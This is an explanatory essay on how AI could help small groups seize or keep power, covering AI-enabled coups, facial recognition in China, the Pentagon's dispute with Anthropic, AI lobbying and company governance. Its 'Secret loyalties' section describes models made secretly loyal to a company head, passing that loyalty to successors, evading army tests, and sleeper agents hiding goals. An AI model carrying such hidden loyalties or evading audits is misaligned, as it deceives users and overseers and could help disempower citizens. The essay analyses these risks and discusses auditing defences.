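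## How AI could help a small group seize or keep political power

Governing requires control of soldiers, police and officials, which a developer doesn't gain just by running thousands of copies of its model for every copy an outsider runs. So far, anyone seeking that control has needed thousands of people to go along with it. AI could replace some of those people and help a ruler watch the rest.

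### Why coups have needed so many people

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to take over the government. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one attempt, according to figures Lawfare quotes from *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh also drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to find out why some attempts succeed.

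It is natural to think of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as an armed election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Singh instead models it as a coordination game, in which each person mainly wants to make the same choice as everyone else. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. These made-up numbers show what an officer might gain or lose:

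| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | 5 (promotion) | −10 (prison) |
| Officer stays loyal | −5 (dismissal) | 0 |

If p is the chance of success, joining is worth 5p − 10(1 − p) on average, and staying loyal is worth −5p. Joining is better when p is above 50%. Now suppose the officer hates the president and would value a change of government at 3 units. One officer rarely decides the outcome, so he would get those 3 units from any successful coup, whether he helped or not. His opinion of the president therefore doesn't affect his choice, which depends on what he expects other officers to do.

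Coup plotters try to make success look certain. When they broadcast from a captured radio station, every officer learns that the coup has begun and that every other officer has heard too. Singh took this idea from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, according to Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 failed to make their success look certain. They announced that they were in charge, but the television news that evening also showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and the troops they had sent to Moscow never stormed the parliament.

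Rulers who already hold power face the same difficulty, because soldiers can refuse orders and officials can delay them, as *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* points out. Dictators have often promoted loyal mediocrities, since a gifted general is also the person best placed to stage a coup. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) describes how this leaves the state making bad decisions and coping badly with crises. If a machine were both capable and obedient, the ruler would not have to choose between competence and loyalty.

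### An AI workforce loyal to one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make a coup possible with fewer accomplices. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. These capabilities were far beyond any system that existed in April 2025, though many researchers thought they could plausibly arrive within 5 or 10 years.

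An obedient AI workforce becomes dangerous only if armies or ministries adopt it on a large scale and its makers put a leader's orders above the law. Forethought doesn't expect such obedience by default, because the public and the courts would press for systems that follow the law. Its scenarios describe how that pressure could fail. In one, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival state. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and journalists object, but judges let him go ahead.

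Someone plotting a coup would only have to automate part of the army. Suppose the army has ten battalions, and a coup succeeds if five take part. With human soldiers, the plotter has to win over five commanders, each of whom will join only if he expects four others to join. If three of the battalions are made up of robots that are certain to obey the plotter, he needs only two commanders, and every commander knows it. Each commander then has much more reason to expect the coup to succeed, and so to join it.

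The robots would also protect whoever already commanded them. Officers who wanted to remove a dictator could not win the robots over, so they would have to defeat them. Strikes would achieve little if AI kept the power stations running. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him, so those allies have a selfish reason to resist early. A general who helps a president acquire a robot army, for example, can bargain only until that army makes him unnecessary.

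Forethought proposes that several companies supply the army's AI, that each system refuse illegal orders, and that no one person direct enough of the systems to stage a coup. These defences would partly restore the need for a plotter to persuade other people, who might say no.

Gunitsky, who wrote about this in *Foreign Affairs* with the security expert Bruce Schneier, doubts that dictators can stop depending on people at all. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge their work. The engineers decide which threats the ruler sees, and during a revolt they could delay warnings by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call them digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne. Russia's government seems to have understood the danger of losing such people. When computer specialists began to leave in 2022, it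 offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages.

Most autocracies also have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad. The United Arab Emirates plans to hand half of its federal government's operations to AI agents within two years, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate its largest AI data centre. In June 2026, the American government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the order ended on 30 June, so a ruler whose police relied on one of them would suddenly have lost access to it.

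This is a good reason to doubt that an automated dictatorship would be safe for the dictator, but it is less reassuring for everyone else. If a ruler depended on 200 engineers instead of 200,000 soldiers and officials, the engineers could demand a share of power, while most citizens would no longer have a relative or neighbour whose refusal to cooperate mattered. The ruler may also need the engineers only temporarily. Gunitsky mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves, and one of Forethought's scenarios begins when a company replaces its senior engineers with AI.

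### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. A president could use such systems to get an obedient army without having to demand one in public, where people can object.

Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are the most likely people to create a secretly loyal AI, particularly after they have replaced their staff with obedient AI. In its example, a chief executive tells the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army tests one of the successors, finds nothing wrong and puts it in charge of weapons. Every copy of a compromised model would share the same loyalty, so nobody would have to recruit the copies one by one, as a spy agency must with its agents.

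Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them, so part of the mechanism already exists. But a short experiment with one model is limited evidence that a loyalty could survive repeated retraining and pass through several generations of models. The plotter would also have trouble testing this loyalty, because any realistic rehearsal could leave evidence. Without a rehearsal, he couldn't know whether the models would obey him during the real attempt.

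Inspectors are much more likely to detect a hidden loyalty in a model if they work independently. Suppose five teams examine a model and each has a 30% chance of finding one. If they use unrelated methods, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they all run the same test and miss the same things, the chance could remain close to 70%. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and the code as well as the model's behaviour, and wants security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering. If an army bought AI systems from three developers, a plotter would also have to compromise more than one of them.

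All of this is harder if the developer's technology is far ahead of the auditors'. If a company used superhuman AI to hide a loyalty in a model, auditors might have only last year's models to help them find it.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

The head of an AI company might not need to place anything inside the army to seize power if nobody else had comparable AI. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a leading company might run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion extra workers. The estimate depends on AI needing no more computing power than a human brain does for the same work, which is uncertain. But even a thousandth of the low estimate would be equivalent to 5 million workers.

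A few people could gain control of such a workforce without breaking any law. If one company moves far ahead of its rivals, its leaders or the government may restrict access to the newest model for security reasons. Those who still had access could use millions of copies to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and find gaps in the constitution to exploit. In more extreme scenarios, the group uses AI to develop new weapons or take over an army's automated ones. AI weapons designers might be less likely than human ones to report such a project.

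A small group with a brilliant AI adviser would still face obstacles. Making weapons takes time, and inspectors or spies may notice. The police can also arrest a chief executive long before any secret army exists. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all within a few months of one another in AI development, so a company that attacked would face defenders with similar AI. Cotra still expects every army to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other armies' AI. If research then accelerated sharply, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

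Exclusive access would also make the other dangers worse. A president could use the best available AI to plan how to get obedient systems past the courts, and a company leader could use superior AI to hide a system's loyalty to them. Giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities would weaken all of these plans, but it would also increase the number of people who could misuse those capabilities.

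### How likely is it?

Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. They fear that a misaligned AI might seize power for itself. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post announcing the Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a coup could follow nearly the same steps: developers would build superhuman AI, a small group would control it, and the AI would seize power for that group. Solving alignment would not prevent this, because an AI system can be perfectly aligned with a dictator.

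*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by an author who posts as nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the heads of AI companies add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company's home government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

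These figures are one person's judgements. nonplus combined overall gut estimates with a simple model, but the inputs to the model were also gut estimates, only about narrower questions, and the ranges around them are wide. Breaking a forecast into steps can reveal what it depends on, but it can also magnify small errors. Imagine a route to power that requires four things to happen:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four |
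|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 70% | 24% |

Few people could say with confidence whether an unprecedented event is 50% or 70% likely, but choosing one over the other changes the result fourfold. Multiplying the probabilities also gives too low a figure if the steps tend to happen together. For example, a president who had captured the courts might then find it easier to capture the army.

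The 23% is also conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment being solved. Someone who thought the first was 70% likely, and the second 60% likely given the first, would put the overall probability at about 10% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23). This estimate leaves out cases where AI systems take control from everyone.

Nobody has ever controlled the whole world. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so 25 people would have to overcome many rivals to take control. But those figures come from an economy that still runs on human labour. The 25-person cut-off also excludes rule by a thousand families, which might be little different for everyone else.

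Other forecasters reach very different numbers. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives more than a 50% chance that events are heading towards stable autocracy by default. That is a broader outcome than rule by 25 people, and the estimate relies on a simulation in which the chance to change course ends around 2027. The experts in the Delphi survey gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030. Because the three figures answer different questions, they can't be averaged or used to check one another.

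The ranking of routes is more useful than the total. A head of government already legally commands an army, while a company leader would have to seize or build one. But the 8% understates how much companies matter, because a company is also a partner in one of the two largest routes. The figure also depends on governments noticing in time, which is less certain if the strongest models stay inside the companies.

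### Facial recognition and protest in China

We have much better evidence on how AI helps rulers keep power, because governments already use it to watch their citizens. Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They collected news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 such contracts. One 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

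The study followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. By the paper's summary figures, about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to events.

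Fast economic change might cause both unrest and spending on technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrumental variable. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when protests break out elsewhere in China, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. This gave effects of 0.35 to 0.38, almost twice the original estimate. But an algorithm chose which combinations of weather to use, and the result depended partly on how it divided the data. Across 100 random divisions the median effect was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to the original estimate.

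Places with more unrest bought more facial recognition, so comparing places with more and less of it wouldn't show whether it worked. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets. That weather led to less unrest where security agencies had previously bought more facial recognition. Software bought by other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern cities.

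Agencies that bought more of the software also bought more high-resolution cameras. They later hired fewer police and moved more of their existing officers into skilled desk jobs. This is a small, real example of a state replacing some of the people it uses to control others, although it still needed officers to make the arrests.

The companies gained too. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. Many of them were for commercial customers. Police contracts give companies money and access to huge collections of images, both of which can help them develop other products. Winning such a contract also tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export, though from a low base, since the study found only 176 export deals in total. Repression and innovation can therefore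 support each other, because unrest leads the police to buy software, the sales help companies improve it, and better software helps the police suppress unrest.

Beraja and colleagues infer from recent unrest nearby that a contract was political, but nobody recorded the officials' actual motives. They measure unrest through news reports, and police with better surveillance may also keep more incidents out of the news. Weidmann found a similar reporting problem with phones in Afghanistan. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. Despite surveillance, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

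Chinese officials have been harder to control than protesters. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored objected, and local governments began to abandon it in 2019. The state needed those officials to run its towns, so they could resist in a way that people identified by street cameras could not.

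### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to an army can refuse an order, much as a soldier can. In 2026 such a refusal led to a legal battle between the American defence department and Anthropic. Anthropic had a military contract worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, and allowed the armed forces to use its Claude models for any purpose except mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human involvement. The department wanted permission for every lawful use.

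After months of negotiation failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws in March to label Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. He also told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and President Trump banned it from the whole government. Both men accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic sued, and said the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

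The department's case is about who should decide how an army fights. A general who relies on an AI system needs to know it will work, and the appeals court later accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that could veto military operations would itself hold a great deal of political power.

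Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons safely, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Permitting every lawful use also rules out only what the law already forbids. Most surveillance laws were written when the state had too few analysts to read everything it collected, and AI could remove that practical limit before any parliament votes on the change.

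The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But her ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and buy from another company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

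On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority considered the label a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling left Anthropic shut out of military contracts, but Lin's order still protected its other business with the government and contractors. The company said it was considering its options, including an appeal to the full court.

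The case supports the view that an American AI company would struggle to defy its own government, since officials seriously harmed the company without any new law. It also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little. Soldiers each decide whether to fire, so one soldier's refusal doesn't settle what the others do, but a single rival that accepts the government's terms can supply AI for the whole army. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and they don't limit how it may use AI from a company that accepts them.

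## How those who profit from a technology shape its rules

Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its terms, but AI companies can also try to change the laws that bind them. They have more money for this than almost anyone else with a stake in the outcome, so many people expect the owners of AI to end up writing its rules. The argument applies to any powerful tool and has four steps:

1. A powerful tool gives its users an advantage over everyone else.
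2. The people with the most money and power get it first.
3. They use it to gain more money and power.
4. They use those gains to write rules that protect their position.

Each round would make the next one easier, until a few people had captured the tool.

### How well each step holds

Powerful tools usually give someone an advantage, but people can misjudge who will benefit. Iraqi insurgents, for example, welcomed the phone networks that later seem to have helped their neighbours inform on them.

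The rich and powerful don't always get a tool first. Stateless people on the steppe invented cavalry, and Russian protesters made good use of VK before the Kremlin's allies controlled it. The rich and powerful are more likely to get AI first, because training a leading model is so expensive, but OpenAI and Anthropic were much poorer than Google when they overtook it.

The third step is weaker than it looks. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest, because rivals copied the innovations and prices fell. But a small share of a huge gain can still buy a lot of influence. If AI added $10 trillion a year to the world's output, 2% would be $200 billion, more than 40 times the total spent on lobbying the American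 federal government in 2024.

Competition tends to wear away a lead unless something protects it, so the argument depends mostly on the last step.

### Why five companies can out-lobby ten million people

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against large ones. Suppose a proposed rule would cost ten million people $10 each and give five companies $20 million each, so that both sides have $100 million at stake. Suppose also that either side could spend $5 million on lobbying to change the rule's chance of passing by 40 percentage points.

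The campaign is worth 40% of $20 million, or $8 million, to each company, so any one of them would pay for all of it even if the other four gave nothing. The public could fund its own campaign for 50 cents a person, and each person would gain $4 on average. But one person's 50 cents is only a ten-millionth of the campaign. If its effect is proportional, it is worth about 0.00004 cents to her, so she keeps her money. Even the time she would spend reading about the rule is worth more than that. Lawmakers therefore hear only from the companies' lobbyists.

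Even if the rule costs each person $30, objecting still isn't worth anyone's time. The public then loses $300 million so that the companies can gain $100 million.

Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson pointed out that they can offer members something outsiders don't get, as American farm organisations did with cheap insurance. People also give money to causes they believe in, which his calculation doesn't include. Once a subject becomes prominent enough, voters can punish a politician without organising.

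### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, even when politicians present it as protection for the public. Governments can do things for an industry that it can't do for itself, such as keep out new competitors or hold up prices. In return, a well-organised industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need.

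One of his tests used American states' limits on truck weight in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and to set stricter limits where trucks competed most directly with railways. In a better-known example, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic airline services, and approved none.

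Two laws fit the theory poorly. Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares in 1978, although most of the large airlines objected. It had also passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 over the objections of carmakers, each of which had far more at stake than any one person who would breathe cleaner air. The political scientist James Q. Wilson attributed such laws to campaigners and ambitious politicians who win support by turning a neglected harm into a scandal. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory in 1976, argued that politicians rarely give an industry everything it wants, because each further favour loses them more votes.

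Studies of lobbying also disagree. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) found that companies gained $220 for every dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 American tax break on foreign profits. But the companies with the most to gain probably lobbied hardest, and some might have got the tax break anyway. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that most campaigns to change a policy failed, with almost no link between a side's resources and its success.

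The evidence that money buys access is clearer. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) ran an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request described the attendees as donors instead of just local constituents, senior officials were three to four times as likely to turn up. The experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

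### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies have quickly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, but Google spent more than either, about $6.5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

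Much larger sums went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of November's congressional elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't reveal their donors.

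AI companies and their backers funded both sides, whereas Olson's example would suggest that all this money would go to one. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

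Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) gives a lower total, with $36.0 million spent in support of lighter regulation and $26.8 million in support of stronger regulation.

The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may still have gained if other politicians now hesitate to sponsor such a law.

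The industry then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

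Super PACs can make their record look better by supporting candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI networks, did this. Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races, but it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive general election races called by 4 November, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of the money in those twelve races came from crypto.

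PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) reports that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, yet only 44% of all outside money in the general election backed a winner. Both figures can be true because some losing candidates had very large amounts of outside money behind them. Results like these can't show how many votes the money changed. Donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so spending may have contributed little even to the 230 victories.

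Voters were much more decisive about data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Olson's theory can explain this. The harm from a badly drafted AI law is spread over a whole country, but a data centre's noise and water use affect one town, where neighbours already know one another and each has a lot to lose.

### Which bills passed

| Measure | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
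| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Require safety precautions for the largest models and let the state sue developers | Governor vetoed it |
| Federal ban on enforcing state AI laws (2025) | Leave most AI companies without state regulation for years | Senate removed it from a larger bill, 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Became law |
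| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Impose similar duties | Became law after the governor negotiated changes |
| SANDBOX Act | Let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Set national minimum standards | Proposal, revised in November 2026 |

The companies got only part of what they wanted. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote defeated those that wanted to escape state laws, though President Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. But the two bills that became law mainly require companies to publish information, and the strictest bill, SB 1047, failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and after lawmakers adopted many of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill,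 arguing that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them. His objection is reasonable, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome.

More legislation may follow. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and California has new proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). But Trump could veto any federal bill. Londono (2026) welcomes the possible veto as a reason for Congress to regulate lightly, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

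### Promises that companies make to themselves

Companies could also restrain themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead.

If a three-month pause costs a company billions of dollars in sales and its rivals carry on, the danger hardly falls. The two villages with better weapons faced the same problem. This reasoning is sound but limited, and it is a good argument for a law that binds everyone. It also means that outsiders couldn't rely on Anthropic's original promise, because Anthropic, like the landowners who offered the workers ten years of payments, could change its mind when keeping its word became expensive.

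Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws a similar conclusion from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. He expects the company to let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In the prospectus, Anthropic also describes AI that improves AI as central to its business and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

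Anthropic kept its limits on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon, despite losing business. A company can evidently keep a promise to limit how customers use its product, but keeping a promise to stop improving it is much harder.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, set up five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on almost everything else. A company the co-founders own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

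Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing any of these votes. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The company's leaders had never had extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but leaves a small group to decide on safety and acceptable uses. In theory the trust restrains that group. However, the trust's powers can change, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it. He also thinks the trustees look well suited to general corporate governance but not to judging AI safety. If he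 is right, the trust protects the public much better from impatient shareholders than from the founders.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it added a business whose investors could earn only a limited return. In late 2024 it planned to end the non-profit's control of the business. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

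Critics objected that under the old structure, profits above the limit would have gone to the non-profit, and that nearly the same people sat on both boards. OpenAI replied that it could not raise enough money under that structure, and that a stake then worth about $130 billion made the foundation one of the richest charities in the world. The attorneys general deserve some credit for the foundation's remaining powers, since they could have gone to court to block the change.

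Legal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. A trust or foundation that tried to stop a profitable company from releasing a dangerous model could face a similar revolt.

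### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for "self-serving regulation" and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

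The signatories included Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they rarely agree about AI, so their signatures don't show support for any particular remedy. A few also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models.

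Anthropic has long answered such criticism by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This defence is weak because every developer can use it, and if they all do, they produce the race that each says it cannot avoid. It is more convincing from a company that also asks for laws to slow everyone down, as Anthropic does, but critics see that lobbying as a further attempt to gain power.

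### Why both strict and weak rules look like capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture". Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

Strict rules can help large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If safety tests and reports cost $10 million a year, they take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Sacks had attacked an earlier draft bill on these grounds in October, saying that Anthropic wrote it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".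 The draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If such a training run costs $20 million today and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, it will cost about $3.4 million in five years, and many more companies could afford one.

That is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but lawmakers can address it without giving up the rules. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Amodei cited this exemption for smaller developers in October 2025, in response to an earlier accusation of regulatory capture from Sacks. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

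Weak rules can also benefit a few companies by leaving other people to bear the damage, so a rule's strictness is a poor guide to whether someone has captured it. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) criticises that bill as a cover for broad deregulation. Sacks told CBS in September that safety was up to developers. If the law left it to them, developers and their investors would save money.

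Evidence that a rule's supporters would profit from it also doesn't show whether the rule is justified. The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol when the shops were closed.

It is more useful to ask how a rule would affect its sponsor's rivals. Under Amodei's plan, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If only the leader had to wait, a rival three months behind could catch up, so Anthropic would give up an advantage whenever it was ahead. If every developer had to wait equally long after reaching the same level, the leader would finish each wait first and keep its lead.

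## Why some technologies enriched most people and others did not

A company that leads in a technology, and even writes the rules for it, may still keep only a small part of the gains. Competition has brought cheap cloth, cars and computers to ordinary people. But British workers gained little from the first decades of industrial machinery, and the cotton gin helped slavery spread across the American South. Economists disagree about how much these different outcomes depend on institutions and how much on the technologies themselves.

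### When higher output raises wages

Acemoglu and Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that when machines let each worker produce more, wages rise only if the technology makes an extra worker more valuable to the employer and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. They use the term "productivity bandwagon" for the common assumption that higher output per worker will lead employers to compete for workers and raise wages.

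Suppose ten workers in a workshop each make 10 chairs a week. A new machine lets five workers make 120 chairs a week, and a sixth would have nothing to do. Output per worker rises from 10 to 24, but the owner dismisses five people and has no reason to pay the others more. Better hand tools could instead let each worker make 15 chairs. Output per worker rises by less, but each extra worker now adds 15 chairs a week instead of 10, so the owner wants to hire.

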